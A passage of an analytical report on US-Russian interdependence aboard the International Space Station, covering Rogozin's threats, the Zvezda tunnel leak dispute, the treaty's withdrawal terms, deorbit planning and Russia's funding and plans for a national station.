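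The Christian Science Monitor's headline *NASA suspends relations with Russia, but Putin holds all the cards* summed up a common view at the time, and events soon seemed to confirm it. On 28 April the United States restricted exports of military and satellite technology to Russia. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of Russia's defense and space industries, was himself under American sanctions. The next day he suggested on Twitter that the United States "bring their astronauts to the International Space Station using a trampoline," in UPI's translation (2014). He also warned that if the sanctions were meant to hurt Russia's rocket builders, Washington would be exposing its astronauts aboard the station, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Rogozin Warns Sanctions Could Boomerang, Suggests Trampoline for Sending Astronauts to ISS*.

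The Christian Science Monitor's *Trampolines to space* pointed out that the United States also relied on Russian engines for rockets that launched national security satellites. Russia could therefore have done serious damage by withholding either the engines or seats on Soyuz, but it kept flying NASA's astronauts. NASA had six Soyuz seats in 2014 and six more in 2015, and in August 2015 it signed for another six.

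Carrying out the threat would have cost Russia about $360 million a year while falling oil prices and sanctions were hurting its economy. UPI noted the potential loss at the time as a reason for Russia to reconsider. Moscow had no other customer that would buy two Soyuz crews' worth of seats each year. The Russian segment also drew on American electricity, so stranding the Americans would have endangered Russia's own station program.

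Dependence may still have given Russia some political influence. The United States imposed sanctions over Crimea, but NASA exempted the station when it broke off other contacts with Russia, and Congress had to keep renewing the exceptions that allowed the payments. Russia got this protection without refusing any flights. It is hard to say how much the lack of an American spacecraft contributed, because NASA also needed Russian propulsion and would probably have exempted the station even with a shuttle available. Russia's clearest gain from its monopoly was the higher price it could charge.

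Rogozin's threat may also have weakened Russia's position over time, because it illustrated NASA's argument for an American vehicle more vividly than the agency's own officials had. Congress gave commercial crew 95 percent of the requested funding in the first budget it passed after the annexation of Crimea, and all of it in the next. It had already raised the share to 85 percent in the budget it passed in January 2014, before the annexation, so the threat cannot explain the whole increase.

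### The launch abort of 2018 and the thin crew of 2020

A mechanical failure came closer to emptying the station than the political crisis had. On 11 October 2018 a Soyuz took off with the cosmonaut Alexey Ovchinin and the astronaut Nick Hague. About two minutes later, one of the rocket's four side boosters failed to separate cleanly and struck the core. The escape system pulled the capsule away, and both men landed safely in Kazakhstan. Russian investigators traced the fault to a sensor that workers had bent during assembly.

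Until Roscosmos resumed crewed launches on 3 December, no partner could send anyone to the station. Three people were still aboard. Their Soyuz had been in space since June and was certified for only 200 days docked because of limits on its propulsion system, so they were due to leave by late December. NASA had accepted longer stays before, but a grounding of several more months would have forced the partners to choose between keeping the crew aboard with an aging Soyuz for their return and leaving the station empty.

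NASA had accepted the station's steeper orbit partly so that Russian spacecraft could reach it if the shuttle were grounded. It then retired the shuttle before it had a replacement, which left Soyuz as the only way to get its astronauts to the station.

Because each new Soyuz took so long to arrive, NASA had to order seats about three years ahead and guess when American flights would begin. It expected them to begin by January 2020, so it agreed that Russia would cut Soyuz flights from four to two a year from that month. When the American vehicles were late again, there was no spare Soyuz to buy. The 2019 audit warned that the US segment would have one astronaut from April 2020 and possibly none from October.

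One astronaut can do little besides keep the equipment running. The inspector general estimated that research on the US segment would fall from 1,786 hours in six months with four astronauts to 143 hours with one. NASA does not let anyone make a spacewalk alone, so it was training cosmonauts to help with repairs outside the American modules. The US segment dropped to a single astronaut in April 2020, until Dragon brought two more at the end of May.

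### How the dependence ended

Despite sanctions and higher Soyuz prices, the United States kept relying on Russia until an American company had a working spacecraft, which took about a decade of public funding.

NASA's decision to pay for two vehicles proved crucial. Officials argued that a second supplier would hold down prices and provide a backup, although the budget cuts pressed them to choose one company early. In 2014 they awarded Boeing $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion. Boeing looked like the safer choice because it had long experience and used parts that had flown before. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* found that this record had made NASA overconfident and led it to accept unrealistic schedules.

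NASA certified SpaceX's Dragon in 2020, and SpaceX had flown 12 crewed missions by mid-2026. Boeing's Starliner carried its first crew in June 2024, on a test flight that NASA later classed as a mishap of the most serious kind. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026) reports that the spacecraft's helium leaks and propulsion failures were still unresolved in March 2026. NASA does not expect to certify Starliner before 2027, and the spacecraft's next flight will carry only cargo.

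If NASA had backed only Boeing, the more experienced company, in 2014, it would probably still have been buying Soyuz seats when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Instead, NASA and Roscosmos have since exchanged seats without payment, so that either country's vehicle can keep both segments of the station staffed if the other is grounded.

NASA now depends on one American supplier instead of a Russian one. SpaceX is bound by American law and by contracts NASA can enforce, so a dispute between governments is less likely to interrupt its flights. A fault in its Dragon capsule could still ground them. In 2026 NASA's inspector general found that the agency had not contracted for enough flights to keep the station fully crewed through 2030. NASA will have to buy more from SpaceX or from Boeing, whose capsule still cannot carry a regular crew.

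## Withdrawal rights and what kept the partners together after 2022

Any state in the station partnership can leave by giving one year's written notice. Article 28 of the Intergovernmental Agreement, whose English text appears in the *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie*, requires no reason and sets no penalty. The notice goes to the US government, which keeps the treaty's official papers, so Russia would have to notify Washington to leave. During that year the partners must try to agree on terms that keep the station going. If they fail, the withdrawal still takes effect, and the departing country's space agency withdraws from its memorandum with NASA on the same day.

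Canada accepted a heavier duty because its robots are essential to the station. If it withdraws, it must make sure that the United States can keep using them, and must hand over any hardware, drawings, software, spare parts and tools the Americans request. The United States would pay adequate compensation for any elements it took over.

Russia made no such promise, even though Article 1 describes its modules as part of the station's foundation. If Russia left, it would still own Zvezda. A handover clause might not have helped NASA much. NASA could run Canada's robots with the drawings and spares, but to run Zvezda it would also have needed Progress ships to refuel the module and the controllers in Moscow who operate it.

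The treaty has no end date and no clause for expelling a partner. Amending it requires the written agreement of every government for which it is in force, including Russia's, so the other partners could not vote Russia out after the invasion of Ukraine. The dates governments have announced for the station (2024, 2028, 2030) are commitments to keep operating and paying for it. A partner that did not extend its commitment past one of these dates would still be bound by the treaty until it gave notice of withdrawal.

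### What each side would lose alone

The builders did not design the two segments to separate in orbit. Zarya, which the United States owns and Russia operates, sits between Zvezda and the American modules, so even deciding where to separate them would have been awkward. The table shows how the two sides depended on each other in early 2022.

| Need | Main supplier | If the supplier stopped |
|---|---|---|
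| Raising the orbit and avoiding debris | Russian segment and Progress ships | NASA had no proven substitute in regular use |
| Refueling the station's tanks | Progress ships | No American ship could do it |
| Everyday orientation | American gyroscopes | Russian thrusters could take over, but would use up propellant |
| Electricity | American solar arrays | The Russian segment would have to manage with its own smaller arrays |

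These losses would have taken effect at different speeds. A cut in American electricity would have affected the Russian segment at once. Without reboosts, the station would have sunk over many months, and NASA would have had some time to improvise. But the gyroscopes regularly need help from thrusters, so NASA could not have waited months to replace everything Russia supplied.

The station also needs at least one American and one Russian aboard at all times to operate its two segments, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*. Crews normally go home in the ship that brought them. If every Soyuz carried only Russians and every Dragon carried only astronauts from NASA and its allies, the emergency departure of one ship could leave one segment without anyone trained to run it.

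### Rogozin's threats

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. President Joe Biden announced sanctions that day and said they would degrade Russia's aerospace industry, including its space program. Rogozin, who had suggested the trampoline in 2014 and now headed Roscosmos, asked on Twitter who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall onto America or Europe if the United States blocked cooperation. He said the 500-ton structure might also land on India or China, and claimed that Russia faced no risk because the station did not fly over it, although the orbit crosses the south of the country.

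In early March the state news agency RIA Novosti circulated a mock video in which cosmonauts said goodbye to the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei and left with the Russian segment. Vande Hei came home on a Soyuz as planned, landing in Kazakhstan with two cosmonauts on 30 March. He had spent 355 days in space, then an American record, according to *U.S.-Russian ISS Commission* (2025). A few days later Rogozin said that normal relations on the station could return only when Western governments lifted their sanctions completely.

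Other joint projects did end. Roscosmos withdrew its staff from Europe's launch site in French Guiana within days of the invasion, and in March it stopped supplying rocket engines to the United States. ESA suspended a Mars mission for which Russia was to provide the launch and the landing platform. These breaks were expensive, especially for ESA, which was left with a nearly finished rover and no way to send it to Mars. But neither side had to endanger a crew or abandon hardware in orbit to end these projects.

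Moscow and Houston kept running the station together through all this. Rogozin's threat had the same weakness as in 2014, because Russia would have lost its own segment too. It was also less frightening this time because NASA could now launch its own astronauts, though losing Russian propulsion was still a danger.

### The seat swap and the date of departure

On 15 July 2022 President Vladimir Putin replaced Rogozin with Yuri Borisov, a deputy prime minister. The same day, NASA and Roscosmos announced that they would fly each other's crew members without payment. Frank Rubio went up on a Soyuz that September, and Anna Kikina became the first cosmonaut to fly on Dragon in October.

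Eleven days after his appointment, Borisov told Putin that Russia would meet its obligations to its partners but had decided to leave the station after 2024. "After 2024" could mean any later year, though many news reports treated the statement as an announcement that Russia was quitting. NASA said it had received no official notice, and Russia did not give the one year's notice of withdrawal required by Article 28. The agencies had agreed to exchange crews only days earlier, which also suggests that nobody working on the program expected a quick exit.

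The swaps soon proved useful. When Rubio's Soyuz lost its coolant in December 2022, NASA moved his custom seat liner to the docked Dragon so he could escape in it if necessary. Russia sent up an empty Soyuz to replace the damaged one, and Rubio's stay stretched to 371 days. In January 2026 NASA brought a four-person Dragon crew home early because one member had a medical problem. Because of the swap, one American, Chris Williams, was still aboard. He had arrived on a Soyuz and stayed with two cosmonauts, keeping the US segment running until the next Dragon came in February.

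Russia kept changing its departure date. The United States had committed at the end of 2021 to operating the station through 2030, Europe and Japan agreed in 2022, and Canada followed in 2023. NASA's *2023 Multilateral Coordination Board Joint Statement* (2023) welcomed these commitments along with Russia's, which ran only through 2028. As late as August 2025, Dmitry Bakanov, Borisov's successor, said that he and American officials had agreed to run the station until 2028 and then begin bringing it down, The Moscow Times reported.

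In July 2026 Bakanov accepted 2030 as well, after meeting NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, at Baikonur, where no NASA administrator had attended a launch since 2018. The two also extended the seat swaps to 2030 and discussed technical standards that both countries could use on future stations. According to The Moscow Times, the office of Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, said the governments had worked out a joint program to end flights in late 2030.

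The agreement came a month after the two agencies' most serious public quarrel over safety aboard the station.

### The leak in Zvezda's transfer tunnel

A short tunnel at the rear of Zvezda, called the PrK, leads to a docking port for Progress ships. Air has been leaking from the tunnel since 2019. In October 2020 the crew found the first crack, about four centimeters long, and patched it. By the end of 2021 cosmonauts had found at least six, which they covered with sealant and plastic film, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet.

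The patches slowed the leak but did not stop it. According to figures from NASA and its inspector general in Antena 3's *Rusia nu a reușit nici după 7 ani să repare scurgerea*, the loss doubled in February 2024 to a little over 0.9 kilograms of air a day and peaked in April at about 1.7. NASA raised the leak to its highest level of risk. Supply ships can replace that much air, but the greater fear is that a crack might suddenly spread. In Axios' *Why the International Space Station keeps leaking* (2026), the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell called this unlikely but possible, and said it could mean losing the station and its crew. Roscosmos maintained that the leak did not threaten the crew or the onboard systems.

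The agencies also disagreed about the cause. Russian engineers thought it was most likely metal fatigue from tiny, repeated vibrations. NASA suspected several causes acting together, including air pressure and mechanical loads, stresses left in the metal, the properties of the material, and exposure to the environment, according to Portfolio's *Megálljt parancsolt az Egyesült Államok Oroszországnak* (2026). The cause matters for repairs because engineers can look for cracks where the vibration is worst and seal them if vibration alone is responsible, but new cracks could appear in places nobody has checked if the metal itself is part of the problem.

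No one had the authority to settle the argument. If NASA had issued a formal ruling, Russia could have declined to apply it to Zvezda while the two sides consulted. Article 23 lets the partners send an unresolved issue to mediation or arbitration, but only if those concerned agree.

The US-Russian Joint Commission, which combines expert panels from both sides, advises the agencies. In September 2024 it could not agree on the cause of the leak or on the risk. It recommended bringing in independent specialists, and both agencies accepted. *U.S.-Russian ISS Commission* reports that in February 2025 the commission was still calling for the two countries' experts to meet in person. Meanwhile, NASA had taken a precaution that did not require the two sides to agree on the cause. Whenever cosmonauts opened the hatch to the tunnel, the crew had to close the hatch between the Russian and American segments,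 so that a sudden rupture would not empty the whole station of air.

NASA reported in January 2026 that it could no longer measure any loss from the leak, but the leak had returned by May.

#### The bracket and the saw

In the first week of June 2026, while cosmonauts were unloading a Progress, Roscosmos found that the tunnel was losing two pounds (0.9 kilograms) of air a day and identified new places where it might be leaking. Roscosmos decided to cut away a bracket to see one of them better. NASA thought this method could increase the risk to the surrounding structure.

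Ars Technica's *Russia appears set to address long-term, serious space station cracks* gives NASA's side of the argument, based on NASA officials, at least one of them unnamed. Roscosmos had not shown NASA an analysis of the problem or explained why its repair would work. NASA officials threatened to put the astronauts into their spacesuits aboard Dragon, which would show the world that NASA disagreed. "They didn't care," one official said. On Friday 5 June the cosmonauts seemed to drop the plan, then approached the tunnel with a saw while Roscosmos ignored messages from NASA. Roscosmos might describe the exchange differently.

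NASA ordered five of the seven people aboard into Dragon at 9:03 that morning, Eastern time, according to Scientific American's *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks*. The five were Williams and the four members of Crew-12, including the cosmonaut Andrey Fedyaev. About an hour and a half later, Mission Control called off the precaution and told the crew, "Our Russian colleagues have elected to perform measurements only today," according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA crew briefly shelters inside Dragon capsule* (2026). *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter* noted that Roscosmos's public statement mentioned only "NASA astronauts" taking shelter, omitting Fedyaev. Roscosmos later applied more sealant instead of cutting the bracket.

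NASA could not order the two cosmonauts in the Russian segment to stop using the saw, but it could move the people it was responsible for, including a Russian who had arrived on an American spacecraft, and let the public see that it had done so. Roscosmos may have stopped because of this or because its engineers had second thoughts, but the public record doesn't show which.

#### A closure that Roscosmos denies

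On 26 October 2026, The Insider reported a claim by Georgy Trishkin, a Russian launch analyst citing unnamed sources, that NASA had pressed Roscosmos into closing the tunnel. Progress ships would still dock behind it to raise the station's orbit, but the crew would not open the hatch to unload them. The space journalist Anatoly Zak also reported a permanent closure, and Ars Technica cited two anonymous NASA officials. Neither agency had confirmed the decision.

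Bakanov denied it three days later. "We are not mothballing anything," he told reporters, according to Коммерсантъ's *Глава «Роскосмоса» опроверг сообщения о консервации модуля «Звезда» на МКС* (2026). His deputy Sergei Krikalev had said that the compartment was at a pressure of 200 to 250 millimeters of mercury and could still be used for refueling and reboost.

The two versions may conflict less than they seem to. Normal cabin pressure is about 760 millimeters of mercury, so the tunnel was at roughly a third of that or less. Lower pressure puts less strain on the walls and reduces the leak, but cosmonauts could not carry cargo through the tunnel without first letting the air back in. Engine firings and propellant transfers do not require anyone to go inside, so Roscosmos could truthfully say that the port was working while the crew stayed out of the tunnel.

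The next cargo flight was consistent with the reports of a closure. Over the previous five years Progress ships had alternated between two Russian modules, Zvezda and Poisk, and Zvezda was next. But on 26 November Progress MS-36 docked at Rassvet, a module that usually receives crewed ships, according to Коммерсантъ's *Грузовой корабль «Прогресс МС-36» с «Теледроидом» пристыковался к МКС*. Zak, in *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda*, had expected the ship to unload at Poisk and then move to Zvezda's rear port with the hatches shut. He was wrong about the first port but may still be right about the rest. Neither agency had confirmed a date for the move when Berliner Zeitung's *Mehr als 2,4 Tonnen und ein Roboter-Torso* reported the docking.

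If the closure is real, NASA got most of what it wanted after seven years of leaks. Russia kept the functions it valued most but has to dock most cargo ships twice. The compromise also let the two agencies agree to keep people out of the tunnel without agreeing on why it had cracked or how dangerous it was.

### Reboost by American ships

The annex to the 1998 agreement lists Russian and European craft "to supply and to reboost" the station, but American craft only "to supply" it. In practice, the shuttle also raised the station's orbit during its visits, but after it retired NASA relied for this on Russia and, until 2015, on Europe's ATVs.

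NASA was already preparing another way to raise the station's orbit when Rogozin made his threats. In June 2022 Cygnus, a cargo ship built by the American company Northrop Grumman, fired its engine for five minutes and raised part of the orbit by about half a mile. But the Antares rocket that launched Cygnus used Russian engines and a first stage from Ukraine. The war ended production of that version, so Northrop Grumman had to buy launches from SpaceX.

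SpaceX's cargo Dragon first raised the station's orbit in November 2024. Another Dragon arrived in August 2025 with extra propellant and two engines in its trunk, the unpressurized section behind the capsule. It made a series of longer burns over the following months. NASA could now keep the station in orbit for some time without Russia's Progress ships, if it devoted American cargo ships to the job.

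These ships replace only part of what Russia supplies. They cannot refill the tanks in Zvezda and Zarya. The best port for reboost is still the one behind the leaking tunnel, because a ship docked there has its engines in line with the station's main axis.

### Bringing the station down

The partners cannot safely abandon the station, because drag would bring it down at an unpredictable time and place, and large pieces would survive the fall. Its orbit passes over most of the world's population. A controlled return requires engines strong enough to steer about 400 tons into an empty part of the Pacific.

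NASA first planned to use several Progress ships to deorbit the station, then concluded that the job needed a more powerful vehicle. SpaceX is building one under a contract worth $843 million, excluding the launch. NASA will own and operate it, unlike the crew and cargo Dragons, which SpaceX owns and operates.

The backup plan for deorbiting the station still depends on Russia, because it uses two Progress ships and the Russian segment's own engines. It works only if the tanks in Zvezda and Zarya are full enough, and in February 2025 the agencies planned to have them ready by 2028, the year the American vehicle was due. The Joint Commission wanted both the main system and the backup in place before the station's orbit was lowered, a process that takes about two and a half years, so the final descent could come no earlier than late 2030. *U.S.-Russian ISS Commission* observes that this timeline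 made Elon Musk's suggestion that month, to bring the station down within about two years, look unsafe.

The leak affects this plan too, because a rupture could force the crew to leave before the American vehicle arrived. The partners would then have to use mostly Russian equipment to dispose of a damaged station.

Russia could not escape responsibility by leaving early. Under Article 28, a departing state keeps its obligations under Article 17, which covers international liability for damage caused by space objects. The partners have waived most claims against one another, but a country outside the partnership could still claim compensation if debris landed on it. If a Russian withdrawal led to an uncontrolled fall of the station, Russia would therefore be exposed to claims for damage it had made more likely.

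### Why the partnership held

The projects that collapsed in 2022 are the best evidence for Stephen Roach's preferred explanation, mutual dependence. Within weeks, Russia and the West abandoned engine sales, launches from French Guiana and the Mars mission, but they kept the one project in which each side's hardware would soon have run into problems without the other's. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the station was also the only one of these projects with people aboard, and governments might have protected a crew even if the segments had been separable.

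Dependence explains the later extension less well. By July 2026 NASA needed Russia less than in 2022, because it had American ships that could raise the station's orbit and had a deorbit vehicle on order. Russia nevertheless promised two more years. But Russia still depended on the ISS, since its new national station was only planned and its cosmonauts had no other regular destination. NASA also had no commercial station ready to take over, and Ars Technica's *A "disaster waiting to happen"?* (2026) reported that industry officials were worried about the availability of Dragon, the only American ship carrying regular crews.

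Prestige is hard to separate from this, and it helps explain why Russia threatened to leave the station but stayed. A country that has kept people in orbit for decades does not want to stop, and leaving would have forced Russia to. But prestige also encouraged the threats, since Rogozin could use them to present himself as standing up to the United States as long as nobody carried them out.

The treaty probably mattered less, since any government could leave by giving a year's written notice. It did make a sudden break harder to justify, and because it had no expulsion clause, Western governments had no simple way to respond to domestic pressure to expel Russia. But they showed little sign of wanting to expel it, and the legal agreements behind the Mars mission did not save that mission.

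Working habits kept the station running from day to day. Controllers in Houston and Moscow had shared procedures for more than two decades, so they could bring Vande Hei home even while the head of Roscosmos traded insults with American astronauts online. But European and Russian scientists had also worked together for years on the Mars rover, and that familiarity was not enough to save their joint project. And in June 2026, according to NASA officials, Roscosmos stopped answering messages about a repair that could have endangered everyone aboard.

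The gap between the US and Russian end dates for the station may soon test these explanations again. Turner (2026) reported in *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks* that NASA and Congress want to keep the station until at least 2032. Russia has agreed only to 2030. If NASA's new vehicles work as planned, NASA will need less Russian help to raise the station's orbit and dispose of it. It will still need Moscow to keep operating Zvezda, which will by then have been in orbit for more than 30 years.

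## Independent capability: Russia inside the partnership, China outside it

To fly people in space on its own, a country needs a crewed spacecraft, a rocket, a launch pad and a destination. Russia had all four in 1993, including the only working space station. At the end of 2026 it still builds the Soyuz spacecraft and its rocket and has one pad for launching crews, but its cosmonauts' only regular destination is a station it shares. The partnership may have helped Russia keep some of these abilities, or it may have led Russia to give up others.

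### Foreign money in the 1990s

Russian state funding for space had almost disappeared by the end of the 1990s. Yuri Koptev, still head of the space agency, said in June 2000 that it was 7 billion rubles a year, down from 131 billion in 1989 at constant prices, according to SpaceDaily's *Russian Space Capabilities In Danger Warns Koptev* (2000). That is a fall of about 95 percent. The agency's own budget for 1999 was 3 billion rubles, according to Aviation Week's *Russian Space Agency gets tightest budget ever for FY '99*. At that year's rate of about 25 rubles to the dollar, this was roughly $120 million, less than the average of $160 million a year that NASA had paid Russia from 1994 to 1998.

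The table compares foreign and state money at three stages. The rows measure different things, so they show only the rough direction of change.

| Period | From abroad | From the Russian state |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2000 | 64% of the industry's financing | 36% |
| First ten years of selling space services abroad | More than $5 billion | About $4 billion |
| 2013–2020 | $2.4 billion for NASA's Soyuz seats on flights from 2013 to 2018 | $25.7 billion |

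Koptev gave the first pair of figures in SpaceDaily's *Russian Space Industry Recovers To 1993 Levels* (2000). Yuri Semenov, the head of Energia, gave the second pair in an interview summarized in Interfax's *Russian space industry earns above USD5bn on foreign markets in 10 years*. Both men wanted more state money, so they had reason to stress how little they were getting. The state figure for 2013 to 2020 comes from the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Space Program After 2024* (2024).

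Satellite launches brought in more of the early foreign income than space stations did. Semenov attributed $2.5 billion to launches of foreign satellites on the Proton rocket and just over $1 billion to programs aboard Mir. FlightGlobal reported that, for several years, commercial Proton launches had brought in more money than the national space budget, and that almost 100 Russian and Ukrainian suppliers shared the proceeds. But the United States had opened the launch market to Russia as part of the 1993 exchange, so this income was also partly a result of the wider bargain.

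The station itself gave Russian factories steady work. It needed at least two Soyuz spacecraft a year as lifeboats, four a year from 2009 to 2020, and regular deliveries by Progress cargo ships. Each flight used up a spacecraft and a rocket, so the factories always had more to build. NASA also paid for the Zarya module and helped Russia finish Zvezda, and in 2010 a shuttle carried up another Russian module, Rassvet. The Foreign Policy Research Institute concludes that American support was critical to keeping the Russian industry from decaying in the 1990s.

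### The end of Mir

Russia could not afford two stations. By November 1999 Mir was flying without a crew. That month, according to the Russian magazine Novosti Kosmonavtiki, Koptev explained why Mir should be scrapped, and the lower house of parliament approved money to send crews to the station in 2000. In April 2000 Vladimir Putin, then president-elect, said that Mir must be preserved and that Russia would also meet its international commitments, SpaceDaily reported. In March 2001 Russia steered Mir into the Pacific.

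NASA had wanted Russia to concentrate on the new station, and Koptev's agency took the same side against parliament, so the partnership probably hastened Mir's end. Even without the partnership, Mir seems unlikely to have had a long future, because it was 15 years old, had suffered a fire and a collision, and had one module that its crews never managed to reseal.

The larger loss was Mir-2, the planned successor. Its core module became Zvezda, which Russia still owns and operates, but as part of a station that draws power from American solar arrays. In 1998 Russia promised a power platform that would have made its segment more self-sufficient, but it never launched the platform.

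In January 2004 Koptev said that maintaining the shared station would take 42 percent of that year's space program money, according to Interfax's *Russian aerospace agency to have USD632m for 2004 aircraft/spacecraft programs*. That left less for a new spacecraft or a separate Russian station, although keeping Mir or building Mir-2 would also have cost money.

### Nauka and the Soviet stockpile

Nauka, Russia's main laboratory on the station, began as the spare FGB that NASA had declined to use as a backup in the 1990s. Russia planned to turn it into a laboratory and launch it in 2007, but it didn't reach the station until July 2021. Part of the delay came from metal debris that workers found in its fuel system in 2013, which took years to deal with.

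A shortage of foreign money cannot fully explain the delay, which covered the years when NASA was paying the most for Soyuz seats. That money kept existing production going but did not get Nauka, the one large new Russian laboratory, into orbit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that every module Russia launched between 1992 and 2021, including Nauka, used hulls and other parts from Soviet stocks. The next large one, a science and power module known by its Russian initials NEM, would be the first that Russia had built from scratch.

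Russia's rockets also changed slowly. The Space Review's *The more things change…*, by a former member of NASA's Russia team, reports 17 Russian launches in 2024, 15 of them on versions of Soyuz, a rocket descended from the one that launched Sputnik in 1957. Russia started work on a replacement rocket family, Angara, in 1992, but had flown it only nine times by mid-2025. Russia has also spent almost 20 years developing a successor to the Soyuz spacecraft, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute sees no chance of it entering service before the 2030s.

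NASA's orders rewarded Russia for continuing to build what already worked, but the partnership is unlikely to be the main reason Russia's space program changed slowly. Programs that had little to do with the station were just as late. One was the Angara rocket, which was meant mostly for launching satellites. Russia also planned to renew its GLONASS navigation system with a new generation of satellites in the 2010s, but put only six of these in orbit between 2011 and 2023.

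### What Russia might have done alone

Those who say the partnership sustained Russian spaceflight assume that Moscow would not have replaced the foreign money, so that without it Mir would have come down with no successor and the Soyuz factories would have lost their main customer. Those who think the partnership supplanted an independent program assume that a government that valued crewed flight so highly would have paid for Mir-2, or at least for newer vehicles.

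The first assumption is much more believable for the 1990s, because a government that could not pay for Zvezda on time was unlikely to pay for a whole station, its supply ships and its crews.

The second assumption is stronger for the 2000s, when oil revenue was filling the Russian treasury. A Space Review article argues that the government put its money into navigation satellites and military projects and expected the civil program to find income elsewhere, mainly from foreign partners. GLONASS received about $3.9 billion between 2002 and 2011, roughly what NASA eventually paid for all its Soyuz seats. The state could therefore have spent more on crewed flight, and NASA's payments may have let it spend less. The article's author dealt with Russian officials while at NASA from 2001 to 2010 and is critical of them, so the view is informed but not neutral.

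Budget papers could help settle the question. If they show that the finance ministry cut the civil program's funding because seat sales were rising, NASA's payments were partly replacing Russian money. The accounts of Energia and Khrunichev would show whether the foreign income went into new designs or running costs. These records are unlikely to become public soon, because Russia has classified much of its space budget since 2022.

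On the evidence available, the partnership probably saved Russian crewed flight in the 1990s and later made it easier to put off renewing it.

### After the seat sales stopped

The end of NASA's payments was a partial test. The last seat NASA bought was on the Soyuz that launched in October 2020. Russia then lost most of its other Western customers after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Yuri Borisov, who then headed Roscosmos, said that 180 billion of 230 billion rubles in contracts had been with countries Russia now considered unfriendly, mainly for engines and launches, according to Interfax's *Russian space industry seeing trend towards loss reduction*. The Moscow Times' *Russian Space Agency Says Break With West Cost It $2.1 Bln* (2024) puts the loss at $2.1 billion.

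Seat sales in the 2010s equaled only about a tenth of Russian state space spending, but they mattered far more to crewed flight. The Foreign Policy Research Institute estimates that the Russian crewed program costs 35 billion rubles a year, or about $500 million. NASA paid $568 million for seven seats on 2018 flights. The comparison is rough, because NASA spread its payments over several years and Russia was flying more often then. Still, NASA may have covered most of the program's cost in the best years.

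Russia continued to launch crews without this income, which suggests that by 2020 the state could pay for the basic program itself. Roscosmos had planned for a loss of 54 billion rubles over two years and reported losing 33 billion over 2022 and 2023. Those figures probably understate the damage, since extra government spending covered part of the agency's losses. Roscosmos was already struggling while the seat money was coming in. Employment in the industry fell from 235,700 in 2015 to about 170,500 in 2024, and much of that decline may have happened before the war.

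Launch numbers are a less reliable measure of what Russia can do. Russia is launching less often than at any time since 1961, but part of the recent drop came from customers canceling, which left Roscosmos with finished rockets and no payloads for them. By January 2026, Roscosmos faced a possible shortage of rockets instead. Lapointe (2026) reported in *Ukraine Strikes Rocket Factory Critical to Russia’s Space Program* that Dmitry Baranov, a Roscosmos official, said orders for Soyuz rockets could exceed the factory's capacity by 30 to 50 percent between 2027 and 2030.

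### A national station that starts inside the shared one

Until 2022, Russia expected to keep flying with its partners after the station ended. It hoped for a large role in Gateway, with the same equal standing it had on the existing station. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Roscosmos could not meet NASA's technical requirements, and after the invasion of Ukraine a national station was the only option left.

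In April 2025 Roscosmos still planned to put this station in a near-polar orbit, which would have passed over all of Russia's territory. That December, First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov instead announced an orbit inclined at 51.6 degrees, the same as the International Space Station's, TASS (2026) reported. The change lets Russia reuse hardware it already has in space, because moving a heavy module to a very different orbit would take far more fuel than it could carry.

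| Year | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 2028 | Launch a connecting module, which replaces an existing one, Prichal, on the International Space Station |
| 2029 | Launch the science and power module (NEM) |
| 2030 | Launch an airlock; separate the new modules and Nauka from the International Space Station |
| 2032 | Launch the core module |
| 2034 | Complete the station |

The launch dates come from Manturov's presentation to the upper house of parliament in October 2026, which Interfax's *Развертывание первого этапа Российской орбитальной станции запланировано на 2028-32 гг* (2026) describes. *На смену МКС* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, explains the plan to replace Prichal and take Nauka along. Energia was building the first module in October 2026.

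The plan costs less than building a station from scratch, and it lets Russian crews test the new modules while Zvezda still provides living quarters. It also makes the independent station depend on the shared one for its first two years. The United States may have to agree to the new modules, because Article 14 gives it a say over additions. The core module is due two years after separation, so Nauka and the other early modules would have to support any crew until then. Nauka would be nine years old at the start of that period.

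Russia's record makes these dates doubtful. Roscosmos originally meant to launch NEM as the last piece of the Russian segment but did not finish it in time, and NEM's design relies on imported electronics that sanctions have made hard to get. If the station were delayed as long as Nauka was, it would not open until the 2040s.

### One pad and one rocket factory

On 27 November 2025 a Soyuz lifted off from Site 31 at Baikonur with two cosmonauts and the American astronaut Chris Williams. Its exhaust tore loose a service platform that crews had not secured properly. The platform, about 19 meters long and 17 metric tons, fell into the trench under the pad. All three aboard reached the station safely, but Russia had no other pad that could launch people or cargo to it. In 2019 it had retired Site 1, the pad Yuri Gagarin used in 1961, according to *Russia Completes Repairs to Site 31, Next Cargo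 Launch on March 22* (2026).

Roscosmos announced on 3 March 2026 that it had repaired Site 31, sooner than many observers had expected. *Baikonur Launch Pad restored, clearing path for Progress MS-33 ISS Mission* (2026) describes how more than 150 workers installed a spare platform left over from a refurbishment planned in the 1970s. They had to modify it for the current rocket and maneuver large sections through an opening that was barely wide enough. A cargo flight was due to test the pad on 22 March, almost four months after the accident. Ведомости's *«Союз МС-29» стартовал с Байконура к МКС* (2026) reports that the next crew left on 14 July. In *Russia launches Progress 97 cargo ship to the International Space Station*, Wall (2026) reports that a Progress planned for August did not fly until 24 November, mainly because of the accident.

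The repair showed that Russia still had skilled people and could improvise, but also how much its program relied on what the Soviet Union had left behind. Russia could not have resupplied or relieved a crew on a station of its own that winter, whereas American ships could do both on the shared station.

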